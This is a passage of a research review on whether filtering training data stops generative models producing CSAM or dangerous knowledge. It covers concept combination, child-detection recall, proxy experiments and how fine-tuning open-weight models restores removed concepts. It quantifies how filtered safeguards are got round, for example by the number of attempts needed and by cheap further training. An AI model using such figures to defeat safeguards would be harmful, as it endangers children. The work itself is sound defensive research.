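With the total number of images fixed, models trained on more kinds of combination were more accurate. Adding pictures of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. In another test with colours and shapes, accuracy on unseen pairs was near 40% when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, and 100% once it had appeared in six or more.

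The models never got new combinations of shape and number right, even though they handled familiar combinations perfectly. In most of the failed images, the objects touched and merged. Handling each concept well is therefore necessary for combining them, but not always enough.

Models also did badly when asked for a value of a single property outside the range they had seen in training. One group, trained on circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels, drew in-between sizes correctly 97% of the time, but sizes outside that range only about half the time. These models seem much better at recombining features they have seen than at producing ones they haven't.

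Combining concepts is harder in scenes with several objects. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) withheld from training up to 80 of 100 possible pairings, such as a sphere of one colour with a cube of another. Accuracy on the withheld pairings fell as their number grew, least for colours, more for counts and most for the relative positions of objects. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images narrowed the gap but did not close it.

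The same team then used more realistic scenes that paired everyday objects, such as laptops. When two objects had never appeared together in training, the models often drew only one or got the second wrong.

However, a model that fails a request may still have the ability to fulfil it. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (2026) reports that trained models contained enough information to produce unseen combinations of coloured digits, and of features in celebrity portraits, when the researchers added a procedure at the generation stage. Ordinary requests produced worse results.

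### The two-concept argument

Creţu and colleagues, like Thorn, argue against relying on the removal of CSAM alone. Ordinary web data contain both elements of the legal definition, a person under 18 and sexually explicit conduct, in separate legal pictures. Removing only the illegal images leaves both in place for a model to combine.

However, a picture may involve more than these two elements added together, as the failures with shape and number suggest. Some illegal images show one person, so age and conduct both belong to a single figure, much like shape and colour. Others show several people, which is closer to the scenes that Jeong and colleagues' models handled worst. Age also affects many aspects of a person's appearance at once, whereas a circle can turn blue without changing in any other way.

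Unfiltered web data contains both sexual images and images of children. LAION tagged about 3% of LAION-5B as sexual. Children appear in about 7% of the pictures in CC3M, a smaller web dataset that Creţu and colleagues studied. At that rate, the English part of LAION-5B alone would contain about 160 million pictures of children. A model trained on a dataset from which someone has removed either kind of image would not have both to learn from.

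The least certain step is whether models can make this particular combination, though the structure of legal data favours it. A scrubbed dataset still shows adults in ordinary scenes, children in ordinary scenes and adults in sexual ones. These correspond to three of the four cells in the table of circles and squares, and the model in Okawa and colleagues' experiment filled in missing cells of this kind before any others. Web pictures also show adults and children in many of the same settings, and similar variety helped the models that Sethi and colleagues trained.

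Results on simple shapes may not carry over to large models or natural images. Okawa and colleagues warn against applying their findings directly to large models. When they repeated the experiment on celebrity portraits, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the properties, the predicted order of learning held only partly. The model learned one unseen combination earlier than predicted, which they attribute to the imbalance between men and women in the data. Sethi and colleagues also leave open how far their results apply to natural images.

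*Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) tested whether a model trained on photographs from Flickr could generate unfamiliar scenes, including a cow jumping over a candlestick. Two training captions mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described such a scene. The model's internal activity grouped animals, actions, foods and styles into distinct categories, which could help it recombine them. Sample pictures show what a model can do but not how reliably, and a caption search can miss scenes that the captions don't mention.

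People have made abusive images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, but Thorn notes that this model trained on CSAM as well as on explicit pictures of adults and harmless pictures of minors. Those images therefore can't show whether a model could produce such material by combining concepts from legal images alone. The unsafe output that remained in Friedrich and colleagues' experiment is consistent with combination but doesn't prove it.

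This evidence makes it likely that a large model trained on both kinds of legal picture could combine them at least some of the time, so a developer can't assume that deleting CSAM removes the ability. Deletion may still have an effect. In Okawa and colleagues' experiments, models needed more training and more examples to produce combinations they hadn't seen than ones they had, so a model trained on illegal images may produce them sooner or more reliably. Nobody has measured how large that difference is.

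### Keeping the two kinds of picture apart

If the danger comes from having both elements in the data, a developer can leave one of them out. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), written with the non-profit All Tech Is Human and several companies, recommends that developers of open-source models make their "best efforts" to keep pictures, videos and audio recordings of children out of any training dataset that contains adult sexual content. It also says that developers should never use sexual material to train models built to make people look younger.

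The recommendation doesn't specify which of the two to drop. It applies only to open-source models, where the developer can't filter requests or generated images after release. The paper rates its expected impact as "significant", the higher of two grades, and cites Okawa and colleagues as background reading. But it notes in a footnote that when and how models combine concepts is still an open research question. It also warns that cleaning data too heavily could make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

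The same footnote suggests that testers can stay within the law by checking separately whether a model produces adult sexual content and whether it produces realistic children. If it does both readily and is generally good at combining concepts, it can probably produce CSAM too. This is a sensible warning sign, and it is reassuring if a model clearly can't do one of the two, though further training could change that. A model that can do both might still be unable to combine them, as happened with shape and number.

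Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to the accompanying principles in April 2024, and Invoke joined in July (Thorn, 2024).

The principles the companies signed are looser than the recommendation to filter. They commit companies to "address the risk" that comes from having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in training data. Separating the two would satisfy this, but arguably so would blocking abusive requests or checking finished images. Creţu and colleagues therefore overstate the commitment when they write that companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google pledged to follow the recommendation.

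Progress on this point seems to have been slow. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an update on the first year, reports that companies had filtered several training datasets for CSAM and other abusive material. It states that removing CSAM "isn't enough" and that more companies need a strategy for the risk of models combining concepts. The update relies partly on company data that Thorn did not verify. In December, Thorn (2025) announced a further protocol, written with the UK AI Security Institute, that covers models from training to hosting.

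### Choosing what to remove

Okawa and colleagues' work suggests why removing one element could be effective: the success rates for separate elements multiply. Suppose a model gets each of two elements right 80% of the time, independently. It gets both right 64% of the time, and a user needs three attempts for a 95% chance of success. If filtering cuts the success rate for one element to 5%, the joint rate falls to 4% and the user needs 74 attempts, which is a large improvement but still a weak defence.

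It is unclear how thorough the filter has to be. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of examples of one combination from none to 300. About ten pictures of large blue circles were enough for the model to learn to change colours, but learning to change shapes required more examples and began only above a threshold. They suggest that developers may not need a perfect filter, as long as they keep the number of examples of an unwanted concept below its threshold.

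The toy experiment doesn't establish a threshold for real data. Ten pictures were enough in a training set of about 5,000, but the threshold could depend on the number of pictures or on their share of the set. The same share, 0.2%, would be nearly 12 million pictures in LAION-5B. The threshold also differed between colour and shape in the same small model, and nobody knows what it would be for children or for sexual content.

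Leaving out sexual content is a natural choice for a developer that doesn't want its model to produce pornography anyway, and it would also limit fake nude pictures of adults. But Creţu and colleagues point out that "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define and therefore hard to filter. Even a filter that caught 90% of the roughly 175 million LAION-5B entries tagged as sexual would leave more than 17 million.

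A broad filter can also remove too many pictures of women. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*, OpenAI found that filtering the data for its image generator DALL-E 2 changed the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. OpenAI reduced both changes to about 1% by giving more weight to the kinds of pictures that the filter had made rarer.

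For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters on sexual and violent pictures and relied more on narrow ones for categories such as graphic sexual content. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), this enlarged the training set and made the model less biased against generating women. It probably also let some mildly sexual pictures back into the data, so a developer may have to weaken the filter somewhat to make the model fairer.

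Creţu and colleagues chose to remove children instead, because "a person under 18" is a narrower and clearer category. Their definition also covers partial views of a child's body, since a model could learn from those too. This suits developers who want to keep adult sexual content, but it makes the model less useful to anyone who wants a picture of a family or a classroom. In their tests, removing children made the proxy image harder to produce but did not prevent it.

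The most drastic option is to remove all people, which takes away both elements at once. OpenAI did this for the public version of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021). The full model had 3.5 billion parameters and could combine several ideas in one picture, such as a corgi with a bow tie and a birthday hat. Its developers worried that it would make convincing disinformation and deepfakes easier to produce, so they released only a smaller model trained on filtered data. The filters aimed to remove every picture of a person, along with violent objects and some hate symbols, and left about 67 million image-text pairs out of several hundred million.

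Creţu and colleagues report that GLIDE's developers could not get the filtered model to produce any image of a person, harmful or not. This is the clearest sign that removing a whole element from the data can work where removing one combination may not. The comparison isn't controlled, because the released model was also smaller than the original. Someone other than the developers might also have managed to produce such an image.

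Few developers would accept a generator that can't draw people, because it is far less useful than any current commercial model and most of what it can't draw has nothing to do with abuse. OpenAI also released the filtered model's weights, so users could train it further on any pictures they liked.

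## What removing images of children achieves

Creţu and colleagues tested what removing pictures of children achieves. They first measured how well software can find children in web images, then trained models with and without the pictures it found.

### Finding children in web images

Kireev, Meier and colleagues built the larger of the benchmark's two labelled sets, which they describe in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025). They downloaded 2,267,817 images from CC3M, used an object detector to pick out the 951,217 that showed people, and drew 10,000 of those at random. Two researchers looked at every picture and decided whether it more likely than not showed somebody under 18. They went by apparent age alone and counted drawings, statues and partly visible bodies. They found children in 1,675 pictures and none in 8,262, and couldn't agree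 on 63.

For the second set, Creţu and colleagues labelled 2,000 images from LAION-Face in the same way and found children in 237.

The best combination of earlier tools that Kireev and colleagues tried found only 75.3% of the pictures with children. It used Amazon's commercial age estimator and a language model that read the captions. The estimator needs a face, and it detected none in 15.5% of the pictures with children. Captions often leave children out, as in one picture of a child whose caption was about a dead whale on a beach.

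Creţu and colleagues then compared more than 20 methods. Some searched captions for words or had a language model interpret them. Others estimated ages from faces and bodies, or used a visual question-answering model, which takes a picture and a written question and returns an answer. The best method of each kind in the main comparison gave these results:

| Information used | CC3M: recall | CC3M: false positive rate | LAION-Face: recall | LAION-Face: false positive rate |
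|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The last few points of recall came with many more false positives. On CC3M, a question-answering model that could also read the caption reached 89.8% recall with a false positive rate of 13.0%. Adding a long list of words for children raised recall by four points and the false positive rate by 22. The software also matched these words inside longer ones, so it could flag a caption about a "celebration" because that word contains "brat".

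The team used this combination to filter both datasets. Its recall on LAION-Face was only 87.3%, but the best method for that dataset relied on paid online services and took 7.5 seconds per image. The team estimated that labelling the English part of LAION-5B one image at a time would take 10 years with the best method for CC3M and 476 years with the best one for LAION-Face. A developer can split the work across many machines but has to buy or rent them, and some online services limit how fast customers can send requests.

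### Why another study reported 99%

In *Neglected Risks*, Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025) also asked question-answering models whether pictures showed children. The best configuration identified 99.0% of the pictures with children, but it wrongly flagged 24.4% of those without.

Much of the difference in recall comes from what the two teams counted as a child. Caetano and colleagues wanted to protect children's privacy, so they looked for identifiable real children and instructed the winning model to ignore drawings and children whose faces were hidden. That makes sense for privacy, but an image generator can learn a child's proportions from a drawing or from a figure seen from behind. Creţu and colleagues therefore had to count these pictures too, although they are the hardest to detect.

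The test images were also easier. Caetano and colleagues searched the text of Brazilian Instagram posts in an existing dataset for everyday themes such as family and school, then hand-picked 701 pictures of identifiable children. A random sample would have included more children in the background or at the edge of the frame. The team tried 72 configurations on these images and picked the one with the highest recall, which tends to overstate how well that configuration would do on new pictures.

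The same configuration's recall fell to 71.7% on 100,000 pictures from Open Images, a large public dataset. That figure is probably too low, because many of the dataset's labels were wrong. For example, some adult women were labeled "girl", and the software was marked wrong for not classifying them as children. But it also missed real teenagers.

The 24.4% false positive rate probably overstates the rate for ordinary pictures, because the team deliberately included some that would confuse the models. The software flagged only 15.4% of the 272,245 images in the team's cleaned Instagram dataset, and that figure includes images that do show children. At a false positive rate of 24.4%, it would have flagged more than that even if the dataset had contained no children.

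Neither study shows that software can find every child in a web dataset. The 94% figure is more relevant for a developer who wants to keep a model from learning what children look like, but it came with many false alarms.

### What the filter left behind

The number of children left in CC3M follows from four figures. The team had 2,267,817 images, and 41.9% of them showed people. Of the pictures with people, 16.9% showed a child, and the filter missed 6.1% of those:

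2,267,817 × 0.419 × 0.169 × 0.061 ≈ 9,800

Creţu and colleagues call this a minimum because the object detector that selected pictures for labelling may have missed some people, and the two researchers would never have seen any children it missed.

By the same estimates, the filter removed about three other pictures for every picture of a child.

If children appear in the same share of pictures in the English part of LAION-5B as in CC3M, it contains about 160 million pictures of children, and a filter with the same recall would miss 9.8 million of them. That is a thousand times as many as the filter leaves in CC3M, though about the same share of the dataset.

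People could find more of the remaining images of children than software does, but looking at 2.3 billion images for five seconds each would take more than 1,500 years of full-time work. Creţu and colleagues suggest studying which images of children contribute to a model's ability. An image of a child far away in a crowd may contribute very little. If so, a detector with mediocre recall could still catch most of the images that matter, but nobody has yet shown which ones matter.

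### Children in glasses, before and after filtering

The team trained one model on each full dataset and one on each filtered version, then prompted them to generate images of a child wearing glasses, the harmless stand-in for CSAM. They used a simple prompting strategy on all four models and a more elaborate one on only the filtered models.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
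| Attempts for a 95% chance after filtering, simple strategy | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance after filtering, elaborate strategy | 9 | 7 |
| Average apparent age before filtering | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average apparent age after filtering, simple strategy | 15.0 | 15.4 |

Filtering with the simple strategy lowered raters' confidence that a picture showed a child in glasses. On the scale from −3 to 3, their confidence fell by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 on LAION-Face, after the team adjusted for the pictures' style and quality.

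Koltermann reports that filtering raised the number of prompts needed by up to about ten. That implies that the unfiltered CC3M model needed about two, which corresponds to a success rate of at least 78% per attempt. The 12 attempts needed after filtering correspond to a rate of about 23%. Filtering therefore removed more than two-thirds of the model's successes, but a user can make up for this in a minute or two. Creţu told Koltermann that the task became harder but "not hard enough to stop a determined user".

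The benefit of the elaborate strategy is less certain because the team generated only 100 pictures with it for each dataset, compared with 900 for the simple one. At that sample size, a success rate near 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, so some of the drop from 12 attempts to 9 on CC3M could be chance.

The change in age may matter as much as the number of attempts. In pictures that raters accepted as showing a child in glasses, the children looked 7.9 years older after filtering CC3M and 7.3 years older after filtering LAION-Face, again adjusting for style and quality. The elaborate strategy reduced the difference to about 6.5 years. For some requests, the filtered models were also more likely to return a drawing or a doll instead of a realistic photograph.

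Creţu and colleagues don't establish why the children looked older. The filter may have missed teenagers more often than toddlers, as Caetano and colleagues' software seems to have done, which would have left mostly older children in the data. The models may also have relied on what they had learned from images of young adults to make up for the missing images of children.

The number of attempts doesn't reflect this shift in age. If a user wanted a young child and only one in three accepted pictures looked young enough, the 12 attempts would become nearly 40, which is still very few for a computer. The shift wouldn't make the real target legal either, since pictures of older teenagers can also be CSAM.

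### Playgrounds, mothers and women

Filtering out pictures of children also removes whatever else is in them. To see what else the models could no longer generate well, Creţu and colleagues prompted the models for a "playground", a "mother" and a "woman", 50 times each, and had people rate the results.

The LAION-Face model became much worse at generating playgrounds after filtering. Raters' confidence that its pictures showed a playground fell by 2.3 points on the same scale, almost as much as the drop in the glasses test on CC3M. The CC3M model showed no clear change on playgrounds. The team attributes the LAION-Face drop to the dataset including only pictures with faces, since most faces in a playground belong to children. About 58% of CC3M's images contain no people, so many pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained after filtering.

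Removing images of children made mothers easier to generate on CC3M, perhaps because the model no longer had to learn pictures of a woman and a baby together. Koltermann reports that models trained on unfiltered data often drew a mother with a baby, and that the babies disappeared after filtering. The women also looked older, by 12.5 years on CC3M and 8.8 on LAION-Face. The researchers noticed more mothers with head coverings but didn't measure this.

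Some of the damage could have come from the filter's many false positives rather than from removing images of children, so the team trained two more models using more precise filters. On LAION-Face, the new filter cut the false positive rate from 18.1% to 7.8%, while recall fell by only 1.2 points.

| Effect compared with the unfiltered model | CC3M, original filter | CC3M, precise filter | LAION-Face, original filter | LAION-Face, precise filter |
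|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that a "playground" is one | No clear change | 0.9 points lower | 2.3 points lower | 1.8 points lower |
| Apparent age of a "mother" | 12.5 years older | 13.6 years older | 8.8 years older | No clear change |
| Drawings and dolls for "mother" | No clear change | More | More | More |
| Drawings and dolls for "woman" | No clear change | No clear change | More | No clear change |

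The more precise filter solved two of the problems on LAION-Face but created two on CC3M. Creţu and colleagues conclude that both filters have unintended consequences. The overall pattern is too strong to be chance, because 13 of the 28 comparisons they report for these three requests were statistically significant, and we would expect only one or two if filtering did nothing.

Individual entries are less reliable because the team trained only one model with each filter, and its significance tests don't account for variation between training runs. For example, the precise filter worsened CC3M's result for playgrounds, but the original filter, which removed more pictures, did not. This is odd, and a second training run might not repeat it.

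A developer who relied on a general quality score could easily miss all of this. A standard measure that compares generated pictures with real ones changed significantly in only two of eight comparisons, both on CC3M. It averages over thousands of varied prompts, so it reveals very little about pictures of playgrounds.

Creţu and colleagues expect larger datasets to restore a model's ability to draw playgrounds, because more pictures of playgrounds would remain after filtering. They don't expect larger datasets to correct the ages of the mothers it draws. If a filter removes young mothers more often than older ones, older mothers will be overrepresented however large the dataset is.

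### Applying the result to commercial models

The models in this experiment were small and produced low-resolution pictures. Creţu and colleagues argue that this was enough, because they only needed models that could draw recognisable children to measure the effect of filtering. That is reasonable for showing that a filter with 94% recall doesn't completely remove an ability, but it doesn't establish how many attempts a commercial model would need.

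The proxy adds to the uncertainty, especially for a developer that has also removed most sexual images from its data.

The team also tested filtering on its own, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can add other safeguards, which may work better if users need more attempts to get an image. Suppose a service catches 30% of abusive requests before returning an image and immediately bans the user. If 80% of the requests that get through succeed, a user has a 65% chance of obtaining an image before being banned. If filtering lowers that success rate to 23%, the chance falls to 35%. The 30% detection rate is invented, and Creţu and colleagues point out that an offender can open several accounts. But filtering that looks nearly useless alone could still be worth combining with other measures, and they call for tests of such combinations.

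Friedrich and colleagues note that users of open-weight models can remove safeguards that act when the model generates an image, which makes choices about training data more durable. But in the glasses experiment, the filtered models needed only 7 to 12 attempts even with their parameters unchanged, and users of an open-weight model can also train it further.

It is hard to know whether companies' own filters do better. Creţu told Koltermann that many companies publicly support child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they use or how well those measures work.

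### Does the number of remaining pictures matter, or their share?

Commercial models are trained on far more data than these models were. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to be less effective at that scale, because a filter with a given recall leaves more pictures of children in a larger dataset, and because models trained on more data generalise better. They say their results confirm that larger datasets make children easier to generate, since users needed fewer attempts with models trained on LAION-Face than with those trained on the much smaller CC3M.

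Friedrich and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of training, the share of unsafe images in a dataset matters more than their number. A filter with a given recall leaves about the same share of images of children in a dataset of any size. If the same rule holds for these images, the filter should work about as well on billions of images as on millions.

The comparison between CC3M and LAION-Face can't settle this, because both the number and the share were higher on LAION-Face:

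| After filtering | CC3M | LAION-Face | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated pictures of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 | 53 |
| Their share of the remaining images | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5 |
| Times the model trained on one of them, with repeats | about 250,000 | about 4.2 million | 17 |

Any of these differences could explain why the LAION-Face model needed nine attempts instead of 12. The content of LAION-Face could also explain it, since training only on pictures with faces helps a model draw people in glasses. The difference in success rates, roughly 23% against 30%, is probably too large to be chance with 900 pictures from each model, but its cause is unknown.

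Friedrich and colleagues controlled their data much more carefully, but their largest dataset had 8.6 million images, about a quarter as many as LAION-Face, and they didn't train matching filtered and unfiltered models at every size. In the closest comparison available, removing unsafe images appeared to lower unsafe output by 6.2 percentage points at roughly a million images and by 4.0 points at eight million. That could mean filtering works less well on larger datasets, but retraining the same model sometimes changed its result by more than the difference between those two figures.

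Their unsafe images also covered broad categories such as weapons and nudity. For one specific subject, the number of images might matter more than their share of the training data. The thresholds Verma and colleagues found for celebrities' faces, for instance, were more like a fixed number of images than a fixed share.

The two positions may be closer than they seem. If the amount of training and the share of images showing children are fixed, a model is trained on images of children equally often whether the dataset is small or large, but training on the large one includes more different children and fewer repeats. Sethi and colleagues found that more varied combinations helped their models, while more pictures of the same combinations didn't reliably help. The number of remaining pictures could therefore matter because more pictures add variety, and that effect could be weak for broad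 categories and stronger for a specific one.

Developers with larger datasets usually also train for longer, so their models are trained on each subject more often. Friedrich and colleagues found almost no effect in their single test of longer training, but one test is too little evidence to rule out an effect. Creţu and colleagues could be right about commercial models even if the reason is longer training or greater capability rather than the number of pictures left in the data.

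An experiment that separated the number from the share would need at least three training sets from the same source, such as these:

| Training set | Total images | Pictures of the chosen subject | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 million | 10,000 | 0.5% |
| Large, with the same share | 20 million | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Large, with the same number | 20 million | 10,000 | 0.05% |

All three models would start from the same parameters and process the same total number of images. If the share of pictures showing the subject determines how easily a model generates it, the models trained on the small set and on the large set with the same share should need about the same number of attempts, and the model trained on the large set with only 10,000 such pictures should need more. If the number of such pictures determines it, the two models trained on sets with 10,000 should need about the same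 number of attempts, and the model trained on the set with 100,000 should need fewer. Training another model ten times as long on the set with 100,000 would show whether longer training changes the answer.

Children would be a poor subject for this test because the filter left them in about 2% of the remaining LAION-Face images, far more than a planned share of 0.05%. Researchers would do better with a harmless subject that software recognises almost perfectly, or with synthetic pictures whose contents they know. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing success rates of 23% and 29%, they would need about 830 generated pictures per model, fewer than Creţu and colleagues used for each filtered model. They would also need to repeat each training run several times, which would probably cost much more than rating the pictures.

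How good a filter has to be depends on whether the share or the number of child pictures left in the training data matters. If the share matters, a filter with 93.9% recall would limit a model trained on the English part of LAION-5B about as much as it limited the CC3M model, apart from any effect of the larger model's greater capability. If the number matters, a filter could miss only one child picture in 16,000 to get down to the 9,800 left in CC3M, whereas the best detector in the benchmark missed one in 16.

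## Whether a removed concept returns with further training

Removing a concept from the pretraining data limits what a model can do at release. People who download an open-weight model can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. How useful the removal remains depends on how hard it is to teach the model the concept through fine-tuning.

### What changes when users have the weights

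A company can withdraw a model if it keeps the weights (the model's parameters) on its own servers, but not a copy on somebody else's computer. Open models "cannot be recalled once released", as the University of Oxford noted when it announced a study of filtered text models.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls removal before training "uniquely durable", because users can't reactivate an ability that the model never learned. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that pretraining is a natural stage at which to limit a model's knowledge, because models acquire most of their core knowledge then. Neither argument rules out a user teaching the model the missing concept from scratch.

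Creţu and colleagues want a closed model to withstand a very large number of attempts. They argue that modifying an open-weight model should take about as much effort as training it from scratch, but existing fine-tuning methods take a tiny fraction of that. The distinction between the two isn't sharp, since some companies let customers fine-tune closed models through an online service.

### Filtered image models after further training

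The team briefly trained its filtered models further and repeated the glasses test. The table gives each model's difference from the unfiltered model on the same dataset:

| | CC3M, filtered | CC3M, after further training | LAION-Face, filtered | LAION-Face, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts for a 95% chance | about 10 | 1 | at most 8 | 0 |
| Raters' confidence, on a scale from −3 to 3 | 2.4 points lower | 0.9 points lower | 2.1 points lower | 0.4 points lower |
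| Apparent age of the child | 7.9 years older | 2.6 years older | 7.3 years older | 3.3 years older |

The further-trained model needed three attempts where the unfiltered CC3M model needed two. Three attempts corresponds to a success rate of 63% to 78% per attempt, up from about 23% before the further training. The team rated only 100 images from each further-trained model, so the one-attempt difference could be due to chance. The difference in age is clearer, and it lasted better than the filter's other effects.

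Creţu and colleagues also tested whether filtering makes it harder to adapt a model to depict a specific person who wasn't in its training data. They found no significant difference between filtered and unfiltered models, either in whether the pictures showed the intended scene or in whether raters could recognise the person. The small differences in how often the pictures showed the intended scene went in opposite directions on the two datasets. The test used only 30 pictures from each type of model on each dataset, and five raters from within the team, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the result is to be expected, because the likeness comes from pictures the user adds after the original dataset has been filtered.

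### A character the model had never seen

The filter in the glasses test was imperfect, so a better one might have withstood further training better. Creţu and colleagues checked this with Sprigatito, the cartoon cat they used to represent a perfectly filtered concept.

Before further training, the model couldn't draw the character Sprigatito. The team tried its name and 20 written descriptions, each five times, and none produced a picture of it. After further training, 87 of 100 images showed Sprigatito wearing glasses. The model had therefore learned the character and combined it with something it already knew.

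The name contains "gatito", Spanish for a small cat, which might have helped the model, so the researchers repeated the test with the letters scrambled into a meaningless word. In that test, 85 of 100 images showed the character in glasses. In one version of it, the character came back and the model could reliably place it in a forest but not add the glasses. Learning a new concept and combining it with others can therefore be partly separate steps.

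One author labelled all these images, but a distinctive cartoon character is easier to label consistently than a person's age. The more serious limitation is that Sprigatito is probably easy to learn, because it has one fixed design and the model had already learned about cats and cartoons. People under 18 vary far more, though a model trained on pictures of adults has also learned most of what it needs to draw a person.

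Creţu and colleagues conclude that concept filtering gives "no protection to open-weight models". That is slightly stronger than their glasses results support, since some of the age difference remained, but it seems right in practice for visual concepts like these.

### Deep Ignorance

Experiments on text models have produced much more encouraging results. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology, which could serve both ordinary research and weapons, from a training dataset. They then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. The removed text was a harmless stand-in for dangerous information.

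The stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents in the smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. The team deliberately removed too much rather than too little. The classifier needed less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

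The researchers tested what the models knew with an existing set of multiple-choice questions. Some of these were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance on it.

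O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens (words and word fragments) of the kind of text they had removed. The models improved but stayed "well below the no-filtering baseline", as O'Brien summarizes it in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*. Safeguards the team had added to finished models failed after less than a tenth as much training. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back to the filtered models at all.

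The team detected no loss from filtering in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. They warn that removing so much text could still have effects that standard tests don't reveal.

Filtering failed to protect the models when the prompt contained the information. The team wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a finished model's processing of an unwanted subject, prevented this. But no defence or combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text could also read it, so the model may add little.

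They also question whether resisting 300 million tokens of fine-tuning is enough, acknowledging that this isn't much in absolute terms. Somebody able to run a short fine-tuning job can usually run a longer one. They mainly hope that good training text will be hard to get, since the question set and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to produce, according to their creators.

### Later tests on text and proteins

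Three later studies measured how much further training a filtered model needs to match an unfiltered one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology from English Wikipedia and trained models with 254 million parameters. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) removed medical documents from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with up to about a billion parameters.

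In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the pretraining data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training restored nearly all of the lost ability and cost less than $80 in computing time for the largest model.

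| | Largest model | Removed subject | Further training needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Dual-use biology | Still short after about 300 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | 85 to 92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | 0.1 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens |

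Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model caught up after about one token of further training for every 200,000 tokens of pretraining, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* had not caught up after one for every 1,800 tokens.

Much of this gap probably comes from what the filtered model had to match. Glarou and Jaggi tested how well their models predicted the text of medical research papers. Their unfiltered model had learned from web pages, so it wasn't especially good at this either, and a filtered model could catch up partly by learning the papers' style and vocabulary. In the study by Shilov and colleagues, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of articles as the test used, so the filtered model had to do much better to match it. O'Brien and colleagues asked about particular facts, which a model can't supply by imitating a style.

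Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100, but they base this on the price of the training that O'Brien and colleagues ran, after which the models still had not fully recovered. Full recovery would cost more, though perhaps not much more for somebody who already had suitable text. A filter can also be fairly durable even if reversing it is cheap. The largest protein model needed up to 0.4% of its original training to recover, a far larger share than in either *DETER* or *Deep Ignorance*, and this was cheap mainly because the model was small.

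The studies disagree about how model size affects the further training needed to recover a removed concept. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more, both in total and as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that the share fell with size when they filtered medical knowledge from language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. In Glarou and Jaggi's tests, the number of tokens needed to undo filtering stayed near 0.1 million as model size increased ninefold. The largest commercial models are far larger than those tested, so none of these trends can safely be extrapolated to them.

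### Why images and text give different results

The results of the glasses test and *Deep Ignorance* differ partly because the two studies defined success differently. In the glasses test, a user can keep trying until one picture is acceptable, so a low success rate is enough. *Deep Ignorance* averaged accuracy over roughly a thousand questions, so a model that had relearned a twentieth of the missing facts would score almost as low as one that had relearned none. If the glasses test had reported only average success rates, its filters would have seemed somewhat stronger, but the further-trained models would still have come close to the unfiltered ones.

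The removed concepts also differ in kind. Technical knowledge consists of many separate facts, and learning one seldom reveals another. O'Brien and colleagues used a collection of 24,453 documents for further training. By contrast, almost any picture of Sprigatito shows most of what a model needs to learn about it. The model can already draw fur, eyes and outlines, so further training mainly has to teach it to combine them and associate the result with a name.

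O'Brien and colleagues make a related distinction between knowledge and propensities, such as a tendency to write toxic text. They examined another group's models and found that filtering out toxic and harmful text had not consistently made the models more resistant to further training. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in a small part of the data, but not for behaviour that a model can assemble from ordinary language. They don't discuss images, but an image generator that combines familiar features into an unwanted scene looks more like the second case.

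Data can be a bottleneck for some subjects but not others. Good technical documents may be expensive to collect, whereas the protein sequences in Maiwald and colleagues' study are mostly public. Pictures of everyday subjects are also easy to find, so a developer who filters them out of the training data can't count on scarcity to keep an image model from learning those subjects later.

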